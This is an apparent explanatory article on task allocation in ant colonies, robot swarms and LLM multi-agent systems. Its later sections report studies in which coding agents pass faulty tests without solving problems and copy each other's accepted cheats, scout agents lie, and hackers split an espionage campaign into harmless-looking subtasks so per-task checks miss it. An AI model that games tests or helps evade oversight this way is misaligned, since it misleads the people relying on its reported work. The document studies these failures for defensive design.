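The demands return to their starting values, but A and B have swapped tasks. Agents without memory must make the same choice when the demands are the same, so this sequence is impossible. At least one of the changes must make both agents switch.

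The paper proves that with three or more agents and five or more tasks, some one-unit change in demand makes at least three agents switch. For some populations with an extremely large number of tasks, the minimum is four. A simple rule that works for any number of tasks is to number the agents and have them fill the tasks in order, but this can cause many more switches. If one unit of demand moves from task 1 to task 5, one agent moves from task 1 to task 2, another from task 2 to task 3, and so on. With 20 tasks, up to 19 agents may switch. The proven minimum for 20 tasks is only three, so it is unclear how well the best rule would do.

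Communication removes the problem, because the agents can agree on which one should move. Spare agents also help. The paper describes an arrangement that a designer can adapt by treating idleness as a task. Each real task has its own group of agents, large enough to meet its peak demand, and agents it doesn't need stay idle. When a unit of demand moves from one task to another, one agent in the first group stops and one in the second starts, however many tasks there are. No agent has to switch between real tasks, which is useful if those tasks need different tools.

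### Fixed thresholds with three or more tasks

Agents without memory that rely on fixed thresholds may fail to meet demand. In *Remember the Past and Forget Thresholds*, Dornhaus, Leitner and colleagues consider idle agents that join a task when its current deficit reaches their threshold for it. This can work perfectly with one task. If the agents' thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and so on, a deficit of three attracts exactly three agents. The researchers also found thresholds that work for two tasks, but proved that no set of thresholds works for every pattern of demand across three.

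Suppose there are five agents and three tasks. If only one task is open and it needs two agents, exactly two must respond. Each task therefore needs its own pair, and with three pairs drawn from five agents, at least one agent must belong to two of them. If those two tasks open together and each needs two agents, at most three agents respond where four are needed, even though others are idle. In large populations, some patterns of demand leave a total error that grows in proportion to the number of agents.

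This result depends on agents responding to the current deficit. In the standard threshold model the stimulus accumulates, so an empty place can eventually attract an agent with a higher threshold. But accumulation can also make the deficit fluctuate. When the researchers simulated this model with 1,000 ants, using the thresholds and stimulus rates that Moen reports as a good fit to Wilson's *Pheidole* data, the deficit swung widely, and the swings appeared to grow in proportion to colony size. A model can therefore match the ants' average activity while allocating them badly from moment to moment.

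### When everyone sees the same shortage

*Self-Stabilizing Task Allocation In Spite of Noise* (Dornhaus, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example of over-response. Suppose a task needs 25 workers, and 100 idle agents can sense only whether it has too few or too many. All 100 sense the shortage and join. In the next round they all sense the surplus and leave, and the cycle repeats. Agents with identical thresholds move in lockstep for the same reason. Each agent responds sensibly to what it sensed, but by the time it acts, the others have acted too.

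The cycle disappears if agents act one at a time, because each can see the effect of the previous choice, but this takes longer in a larger population. It is quicker to have every agent that sees a shortage join with a small probability. The table shows the average result for the 100 agents, with and without a delay of five rounds before they see how many are working.

| Chance of joining per round | Rounds to reach 25 workers | Workers when joining stops, no delay | Workers when joining stops, five-round delay |
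|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 6 | 26 | 43 |
| 1% | 29 | 25 | 29 |

A lower probability reduces the overshoot but slows the response, and longer delays require lower probabilities. A fixed probability also causes more overshoot as the number of idle agents grows. If 10,000 agents are idle and a task needs 25, even a 1% chance sends about 100 of them in the first round.

### Using memory to damp the swings

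A little memory lets agents recruit from a small reserve instead of the whole idle population. Cornejo, Dornhaus and colleagues (2014), in *Task Allocation in Ant Colonies*, use five states for this. An agent can be a core worker, a temporary worker, in the first or second reserve for a task, or resting. It still senses only whether each task has a surplus. The main rules are:

- If there is a surplus, temporary workers stop and enter the first reserve, while core workers become temporary but keep working.
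- If there is no surplus, temporary workers become core workers. Each agent in the first reserve tosses a coin to decide whether to return to work or enter the second reserve.
- Agents in the second reserve return to work if there is still no surplus, and otherwise go to rest.
- Resting agents consider a task only after it has been without a surplus for three rounds in a row, and then join with a probability of one half.

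Suppose a task needs 27 agents but has 40, of whom 20 are core workers and 20 are temporary. The temporary workers stop, leaving 20 at work. About half of them then return, which makes 30, still too many. The ten who returned stop again, and the ten who did not, now the second reserve, go to rest. In the following rounds, the workforce is about 20, 25, 30 and 25. The swing has shrunk from 20 agents to five, and keeps shrinking until the workforce is within one agent of demand. Resting agents do not interfere, because the reserves have time to respond first.

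The time this takes grows with the logarithm of the population, so a thousandfold increase in the number of agents adds only about ten halvings. The early swings can be very large because half of the resting agents may join at once. With ten tasks, each agent needs about 27 bits of memory, whatever the population size. The proof requires enough agents to give every task one more than it needs.

However, the method relies on every agent being able to tell 27 workers from 28. Real agents are more likely to make mistakes, especially when a task has nearly the right number of workers.

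### Staying away from unreliable signals

Dornhaus and colleagues describe such mistakes with this formula:

chance of sensing a shortage = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × deficit))

A surplus counts as a negative deficit, and λ determines how accurately agents sense the deficit. When the number of workers exactly matches the number needed, half the agents sense a shortage and half sense a surplus.

Sensing errors make a perfect allocation hard to maintain. If λ is 0.2 and a task has ten workers too many, about 12% of agents wrongly sense a shortage. With 900 agents idle, about 107 of them could join the task. If the surplus is 50, each agent's chance of making this mistake is only 0.005%, so probably none will join. A small surplus can therefore be less stable than a larger one, and the risk grows with the number of idle agents.

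The researchers' 2018 solution keeps the workforce slightly away from exact demand. Agents sense the task twice before deciding, first while everyone assigned to it is working and again after a random few have paused. A worker may leave only if both readings show a surplus, and an idle agent joins only if both show a shortage.

Suppose the task needs 10,000 agents and the signals are reliable when the workforce is off by more than 5%. If 10,600 are working, the first reading shows a surplus. About 12% then pause, leaving roughly 9,360 at work, and the second reading shows a shortage. Because the two readings differ, nobody joins or leaves for good. The workforce is never exactly right, but it stays within about 6% of demand.

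The method prevents repeated swings but allows one very large overshoot at the start, which is slow to clear. If all 20,000 agents in a population start idle, each senses a shortage twice and joins a task. Each then has only about a 0.3% chance of leaving after each pair of readings, so clearing the surplus takes more than 400 rounds.

Dornhaus and colleagues also proved that some oscillation is unavoidable for agents with a fixed amount of memory. If such a population stays too close to exact demand for long enough, false signals eventually cause a large error. More memory and more readings per decision can reduce the error but slow each decision.

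The 2018 method requires all agents to start each pair of readings at the same time. The 2020 version of *Self-Stabilizing Task Allocation In Spite of Noise* removes this requirement. An idle agent needs to check only one task at a time, and it joins that task after five shortage signals in a row. Once the workforce has settled, the workers pause in a pattern that produces a clear surplus at least once every four rounds, so idle agents do not see five shortages in a row. The proof shows that every task's workforce stays within 15% of demand almost all the time, provided that there are about 17% more agents than the tasks need and that signals are reliable whenever a workforce is more than 1% above or below demand.

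The proof applies only to enormous populations, though, because it assumes that every task needs more than 100 million agents. The method may still work in a swarm of 1,000, but a designer would have to establish that by simulation. The more practical lesson is that a population can make small, deliberate changes to its workforce to test whether a signal is reliable.

### Rate equations for a swarm

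If agents cannot sense demand at all, a designer can still set the probabilities with which they change tasks. In a large population it is easier to calculate the share of agents on each task than to follow every agent:

change in x(i) per unit of time = Σ k(j, i) × x(j) − x(i) × Σ k(i, j)

Here x(i) is the share of agents on task i, and k(i, j) is the rate at which agents on task i switch to task j. The first sum is the flow of agents into task i, and the second term is the flow out. Berman and colleagues used equations of this kind in 2009 to choose switching rates for robot swarms.

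With two tasks, the share on task 1 settles at k(2, 1) / [k(1, 2) + k(2, 1)]. To get 60% of 1,000 robots on task 1, a designer can set the switching rate from task 1 to task 2, k(1, 2), to 0.04 per minute and the reverse rate, k(2, 1), to 0.06 per minute. Any gap from the 60% target shrinks to e^(−0.1t) of its initial size after t minutes, so the swarm corrects 90% of it in about 23 minutes.

However, the robots never stop switching tasks. At balance, about 24 robots move in each direction every minute, for a total of 48 switches. Doubling both rates cuts the settling time to 11.5 minutes but doubles the switching to 96 robots a minute. For this split, the average robot switches about 1.1 times while the swarm corrects 90% of a gap, whatever the rates. If each switch takes two minutes, nearly a fifth of the swarm is in transit at any time at the faster rates. With more than two tasks, the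 designer can reduce this waste somewhat by choosing which direct switches between tasks to allow.

The equations do not contain the number of robots, so the same rates work for 1,000 or 100,000. The equations describe averages, but small swarms often deviate from them. The robots also do not respond to changes in demand, so if foraging suddenly needs 80% of them, someone has to send new rates.

To avoid this, a designer can make the rates depend on demand. Kang and Theraulaz do so in a model of insect colonies, where workers switch after meeting nestmates that are doing another task:

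flow from task i to task j = w(i) × [w(j) / N] × [D(j) / θ(j)] / Σ [D(k) / θ(k)]

More workers in a colony move to a task when its stimulus is high or their average threshold for it is low. But if nobody is working on a task, no one can switch to it, however urgent it becomes, and only newly hatched workers can restart it. A robot swarm that recruited in this way would need another means of restarting abandoned tasks.

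The right allocation can change as a population grows. Kang and Theraulaz's analysis implies that small colonies put a larger share of their workers into risky tasks such as foraging, while larger colonies shift workers to safer tasks inside the nest. Their model assumes that workers die at different rates on different tasks and that the colony needs workers to raise new ones, so it gives no reason for a fleet that does not reproduce to shift its allocation in the same way.

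### Whether larger groups specialise more

Growth can also change how much agents specialise. In *Emergent Polyethism as a Consequence of Increased Colony Size in Insect Societies*, Gautrais, Theraulaz and colleagues (2002) simulated threshold reinforcement in colonies of 5 to 1,000 identical workers. All thresholds started at zero, and the amount of work per worker was the same at every colony size. The researchers scored specialisation from 0, for workers that switched between two tasks at random, to 1, for workers that never switched.

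When the two tasks needed half the colony's working capacity, specialists appeared only in colonies of more than about 30 workers, and their proportion rose with colony size. When the tasks needed 80% of capacity, specialists were even more common, but each was slightly less specialised because it sometimes had to help with the other task. When the tasks needed only 20%, nearly all workers remained generalists at almost every colony size.

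The effect arises because, in the model, the stimulus for a task grows at a rate proportional to colony size, while workers forget at the same rate in colonies of any size. At half capacity, if nobody works, the stimulus for each task rises by about 0.2 per step in a colony of ten and by 21 in a colony of 1,000. A worker's threshold rises by 3.5 for each step it spends away from the task. In the small colony, thresholds therefore rise faster than the stimulus, and workers forget a task before they have done enough of it to specialise.

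One task also stays more urgent than the other for longer in a small colony. If task 1 remains more urgent for many steps, workers that had begun to specialise in task 2 switch to task 1 and lose their preference. In a large colony these periods are shorter, so workers have time to strengthen their existing preferences.

The same thing may not happen in robots or software. In the standard threshold model, for example, the stimulus grows at the same rate in large and small groups, which would remove the strongest reason for the effect that Gautrais and colleagues found. Changing the learning and forgetting rates can also create or prevent specialists, even when the group size stays the same.

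Spare capacity can have a similar effect. According to Kang and Theraulaz, division of labour increased with group size in a 2007 model by Jeanson and colleagues because the model assumed that more workers were always available than the colony needed. This might matter because workers differ by chance. Suppose each agent is equally likely to prefer either of two tasks, and each task needs a quarter of the group. In a group of four, all the agents prefer the same task 12.5% of the time, so one has to do the other task against its preference. In a group of 40, the chance that fewer than ten agents prefer one of the tasks is below 0.1%. Without spare agents, each task would need exactly 20 of the 40, and preferences would match demand only about one time in eight.

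In experiments reported in 2018, Ulrich and colleagues saw division of labour appear among nearly identical clonal raider ants in groups as small as six. Larger groups also kept conditions in the colony more stable and raised more offspring per worker. In the researchers' model, most of the gain in stability came from group size itself and less from the division of labour. A larger population may therefore become both more stable and more specialised without specialisation being the main cause of the stability.

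## Testing a specialised population against loss, changed demand and misconduct

A population that is stable in normal conditions may still depend on a few agents or on one signal. A designer can find such weaknesses by disturbing the population on purpose. Five tests cover most of the failures that specialisation can cause or hide:

| Test | What to measure | Healthy result | What a bad result suggests |
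|---|---|---|---|
| Remove most of the agents in one role | Deficit on every task, missed work, time to recover | Replacements arrive and no other task falls short | Thresholds too far apart, missing skills or access, or too few spare agents |
| Return them later | Who does the task, and any overshoot | The workforce matches demand again, whoever keeps the role | Both groups hold on to the role, or a backlog remains |
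| Reverse the demand for two tasks | Time to recover, switches beyond the minimum | A short burst of switching, then calm | Thresholds in a sink state |
| Corrupt the signal | True demand, from a separate source; time until an alarm | Work continues from other information, or stops with a warning | Everyone relies on one source, or nobody checks content |
| Insert a faulty agent | Errors in the final result, copying by others, the faulty agent's share of work | Others catch the errors and give it less work | Checkers have no independent evidence, or false success earns more work |

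The designer should start every test from the same saved state, change one thing, and repeat the test with different random seeds. The removal test also needs a comparison run that removes the same number of agents at random, because removing eight specialists takes away a role as well as eight agents' labour. Random removal takes away mostly labour, so the difference between the two runs is the damage due to specialisation.

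### Removing eight of ten specialists

Suppose that 10 agents in a population of 100 specialise in repairing equipment. The stimulus for repair grows by 0.3 per step and each working agent reduces it by 0.03, so repairs need exactly 10 agents. The specialists have a threshold of 5, and the stimulus stays at that level. The other agents' repair thresholds start at 20 and rise by 0.5 from one agent to the next. Among these other agents, at least eight of those with the lowest thresholds are idle.

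The designer removes eight specialists. The remaining two cannot keep up, so the stimulus rises by 0.24 per step, and no other agent helps for 63 steps. Agents then join one at a time until the eighth joins at step 105. By then the population has missed 617 agent-steps of repair work, where one agent-step is the work of one agent for one step. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long broken equipment can wait. If the reserve's thresholds started at 11, help would begin after about 25 steps and the missed work would fall by roughly half.

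Removing eight agents at random would usually take away one repairer or none. If that run also left a large deficit, the population would be short of agents in general, and new thresholds would not fix the shortage.

When the eight specialists return, 18 agents are at work, and the stimulus falls until it is just below 20 and the last replacement stops. The ten specialists then keep up with new repairs, so the current deficit is zero, but they never clear the backlog of about 500 agent-steps. If thresholds change with experience, the replacements may also keep the role after the specialists' long absence, as Theraulaz and colleagues predicted.

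The number of agents removed can be a misleading measure of the loss when they share the work unevenly. *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance* reports a Gini coefficient of 0.71 for foraging trips in 14 bumblebee colonies, on a scale from 0 for equal shares to 1 for extreme inequality. If two of the ten repairers do half the work and the other eight share the rest equally, removing those eight loses 50% of the work, but removing the top two and six others loses 87.5%. The designer should therefore choose which agents to remove by how much work they do.

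### How real colonies cope with losing workers

In *Who needs ‘lazy’ workers?*, Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017) removed workers from 20 colonies of the ant *Temnothorax rugatulus*, whose workers spent about 61% of their time motionless. They removed the most active fifth from five colonies, the most inactive fifth from nine and a random fifth from six, then filmed the remaining ants one and two weeks later.

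The colonies that lost their most active workers were about as active as before within a week. Most of the ants in the new most active fifth had previously been inactive or had wandered around the nest without a clear task. This is direct evidence that idle ants can act as a reserve, but the colonies weren't filmed in the first few days, so the study can't show how quickly those ants stepped in.

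Colonies that lost their most inactive workers had not replaced them after two weeks. A population may therefore lose its reserve without any drop in output. A designer can detect the loss by counting the idle agents able to do each task, or by removing active agents a second time.

Idle workers do not always step in when active ones are lost. *Randomness as a driver of inactivity in social groups* describes bumblebee colonies in which experimenters removed the most active workers, then created a need for defence or temperature control. Bees that were already active did more, while the idle ones stayed idle. Making up for lost workers can also reduce the number doing other work. In the model in *Resilience of honeybee colonies via common stomach*, a colony made up for lost pollen foragers but ended up with far fewer nectar foragers.

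The experiment in *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation* tested the effect of continued losses. The researchers kept carpenter ants on a floor with one warm strip and moved the strip to the opposite end of the nest and back each day, so that ants had to carry the brood after it. In one group from each of six colonies, they removed every ant that had carried brood, and they continued this for ten days. They removed equal numbers of other ants from a matching group.

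Carrying slowed, and by day 10 all six groups had at least one session in which no ant carried brood. The matching groups got faster. When the researchers returned the missing ants, carrying resumed at once, and 91.8% of the carriers on the first day were ants that had done the job before.

The researchers conclude that the remaining ants could not take over. But at first, other ants did carry brood after the researchers removed each day's carriers. By the time carrying stopped, the researchers had removed 37% of the workers on average. In the matching groups, when undisturbed, about 36% of workers carried brood at least once. The colonies may therefore have had a reserve of workers for this task that eventually ran out, a limit that a single removal test would have missed.

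In *A small number of workers with specific personality traits perform tool use*, Maák, Roelandt and d'Ettorre (2020) studied ants that soak up liquid food with bits of debris. After each trial, the researchers removed the ants that had used these tools. Others took over with no significant loss of speed, and they tended to be the ants that had explored most in earlier tests. When the researchers returned all 34 removed ants, 11 used tools again in the final trial. Returning specialists may therefore take back all or only part of a role, and either outcome is acceptable if the work gets done.

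*How honeybees respond to heat stress from the individual to colony level* reports that nearly all the bees became more active in the heat, and fewer of them kept to one part of the nest. Afterwards, they soon began to return to their earlier patterns. A temporary loss of specialists when demand changes is therefore not a failure in itself. It is a warning sign if agents keep switching roles after enough of them have moved to meet the new demand.

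### Corrupted signals

A signal can fail while the agents that rely on it work correctly. If the repair sensor in the example sticks at 5 after the eight specialists leave, no other agents come to help, and a log of the stimulus looks normal. The designer needs a separate measure of demand, such as a count of broken machines.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language-model agents. They dropped, delayed or altered the agents' messages in a study of more than 29,000 runs. In the sequential structure, a planner, a worker, a verifier and a final decision-maker formed a chain. The flat structure added a direct link carrying the worker's evidence to the decision-maker. In the hierarchical structure, a supervisor gave the worker its task and judged the result.

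With faults, the flat structure completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential structure and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Nearly all of this advantage came from tasks where the fault affected the final handover of evidence, because the direct link still delivered an intact copy. If the worker never received its instructions, this extra link had nothing to carry and made almost no difference.

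Incomplete messages were harder to notice than missing ones. When part of a message was lost, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign, whereas all of them were apparent immediately when the entire final handover was lost. A test that only deletes whole messages would miss the more dangerous fault. The success rates reflect strict scoring, since some tasks required supporting evidence and a run could fail even with the right answer.

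### Faulty agents and the structures that contain them

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into groups of two to five. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical groups, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in chains.

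Huang and colleagues' result seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues' because the two studies use the same labels for different structures. The agent at the top of Huang and colleagues' hierarchies could compare answers from several agents, while Zhou and colleagues' supervisor depended on one worker. Both results suggest that an independent second source limits the damage, however the agents are organised.

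The faulty agent in Huang and colleagues' hierarchies was also never at the top. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested both positions. In one popular framework, an error that entered through the central agent always reached the whole system, whereas an error from an outer agent spread only if the central agent adopted it. A designer should therefore repeat the test with the fault in each role, starting with the planner and the checker.

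Huang and colleagues also let agents challenge one another's messages and added an inspector to correct them. In the two more vulnerable systems they tried, this combination recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Newer models are better at detecting an unreliable source, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In its test, one of four scouts sometimes lied about travel conditions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

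A faulty agent can also attract more work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied agents that had learned to pass automated tests without solving the problem, a form of reward hacking. Several task-assigning models chose such an agent more often than an honest version of it, because its record of passed tests looked better. A rule meant to send work to the most competent agent can therefore give a specialised role to one that cheats.

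The cheating also spread from one role to another. When a model that had learned to cheat as a coder served as planner, all 13 coder models tested cheated at least occasionally when following its plans, and one did so on 41% of problems. With an honest planner, they almost never cheated. Separate verifiers blocked most of the cheating but also rejected some genuine solutions, so the designer has to count both kinds of mistake.

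### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined how misconduct spreads without a planner in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They were told not to write code to fit the test, and they could report the fault instead.

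In the main model tested, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat and the verdict still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. No work was labelled as accepted by the system. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

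The gap between 44% and 2% may partly reflect differences between problems, because a problem that tempts one agent may also tempt its neighbours. The experiments that changed only what agents saw provide stronger evidence that agents copied one another. Whether agents copy cheats also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, an earlier Claude model was among the most likely to copy cheats.

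These experiments did not test division of labour, so they don't show whether specialists would spread cheating faster or help contain it. All the agents in the networks had the same job, and only the experiment with the reviewer included a separate assigned role. Copying made the agents more alike, which is the opposite of specialising.

Cheating did not become a lasting role in the networks either. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that continued in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. Like other roles, cheating lasted longer when the agent kept its context.

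The order of events matters in the faulty-agent test. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted. In the networks, warnings kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but the experiments did not test this.

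### Who answers for a role that no one assigned

If a bad payment gets through after an engineer has made one agent responsible for checking payments, an investigator can start with that agent. But if an agent took up checking on its own and later stopped, no agent has neglected an assigned duty. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with identical instructions looked for security flaws in 15 software projects and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Nobody had assigned any agent a particular kind, so no agent would have been responsible for a gap in coverage.

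Operators can also overlook useful roles. The Bau Lab (2026) describes an agent called Doug that, without being told to, noticed a pattern of manipulation, warned another agent and agreed a more cautious policy with it. An operator who was unaware of that role would not know to replace it if Doug stopped.

Harm can also come from a combination of agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warned of "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes hackers who split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks for separate Claude agents. People were responsible for that campaign, but checking each agent's task separately could have missed it.

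Human organisations deal with shared responsibility partly through a chain of command. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that groups of agents lack an equivalent, because a coordinating agent can see little of the other agents' reasoning, and those agents lack the wider context. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether the owner, the user who triggered an action or the organisation that deployed the agent should be held responsible for that action.

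Better records help establish what happened, but tracing a fault is difficult. Across 95 failed runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found a median of five recorded steps between the origin of an error and its first visible symptom. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents' accuracy at tracing a fault ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending only on where the fault entered the chain. Several investigators can do better than one if they work separately. *POIROT* (2026) combined private votes from the agents involved and beat a single model acting as judge in all nine set-ups. When the agents shared their views before voting, they converged on the same answer and became less accurate.

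Even a perfect trace identifies only a cause, so someone still needs the authority to stop the agents and the duty to repair the harm. A practical arrangement is to name a person for each function, such as payments or code review, rather than for each agent, so that the same person remains responsible when agents exchange roles.

### Stable roles and changes of role

Specialisation may make this oversight easier. If one agent always checks the work, an operator knows which records to read, can limit that agent's access to what checking requires, and can compare its behaviour with its usual pattern. Clear duties also make failures easier to investigate. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which tests methods for tracing failures, attributes a missed error to the verifier if catching it was explicitly the verifier's job.

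This is a good reason to make roles visible, but not necessarily to assign them. A role that emerged unassigned can be just as stable as an assigned one, and an operator can record it once it appears. A job title may also hide a change in what the agent does. Hu and colleagues' results also show that watching each role separately is not enough, because a coder's cheating may begin in the planner's instructions.

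An operator can notice a change of role by comparing each agent's recent work with its usual pattern. If an agent normally spends 90% of its acts reviewing code, the operator would expect 18 reviews in a sample of 20 acts. If each act is a separate choice, 12 or fewer reviews would occur by chance only about once in 2,400 checks. With 100 such agents, that is about one false alarm every 24 rounds of checks. Agents that stay on one kind of task for long stretches need longer records, because their acts are not separate choices.

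For coding agents, Anthropic measured how much of each file other agents had written. An agent that starts making small changes across other agents' files may have moved from building to reviewing, whatever its stated role. Averages reveal some changes too late. For example, if an agent that has never made a payment tries to make one, the operator should check before the payment goes through.
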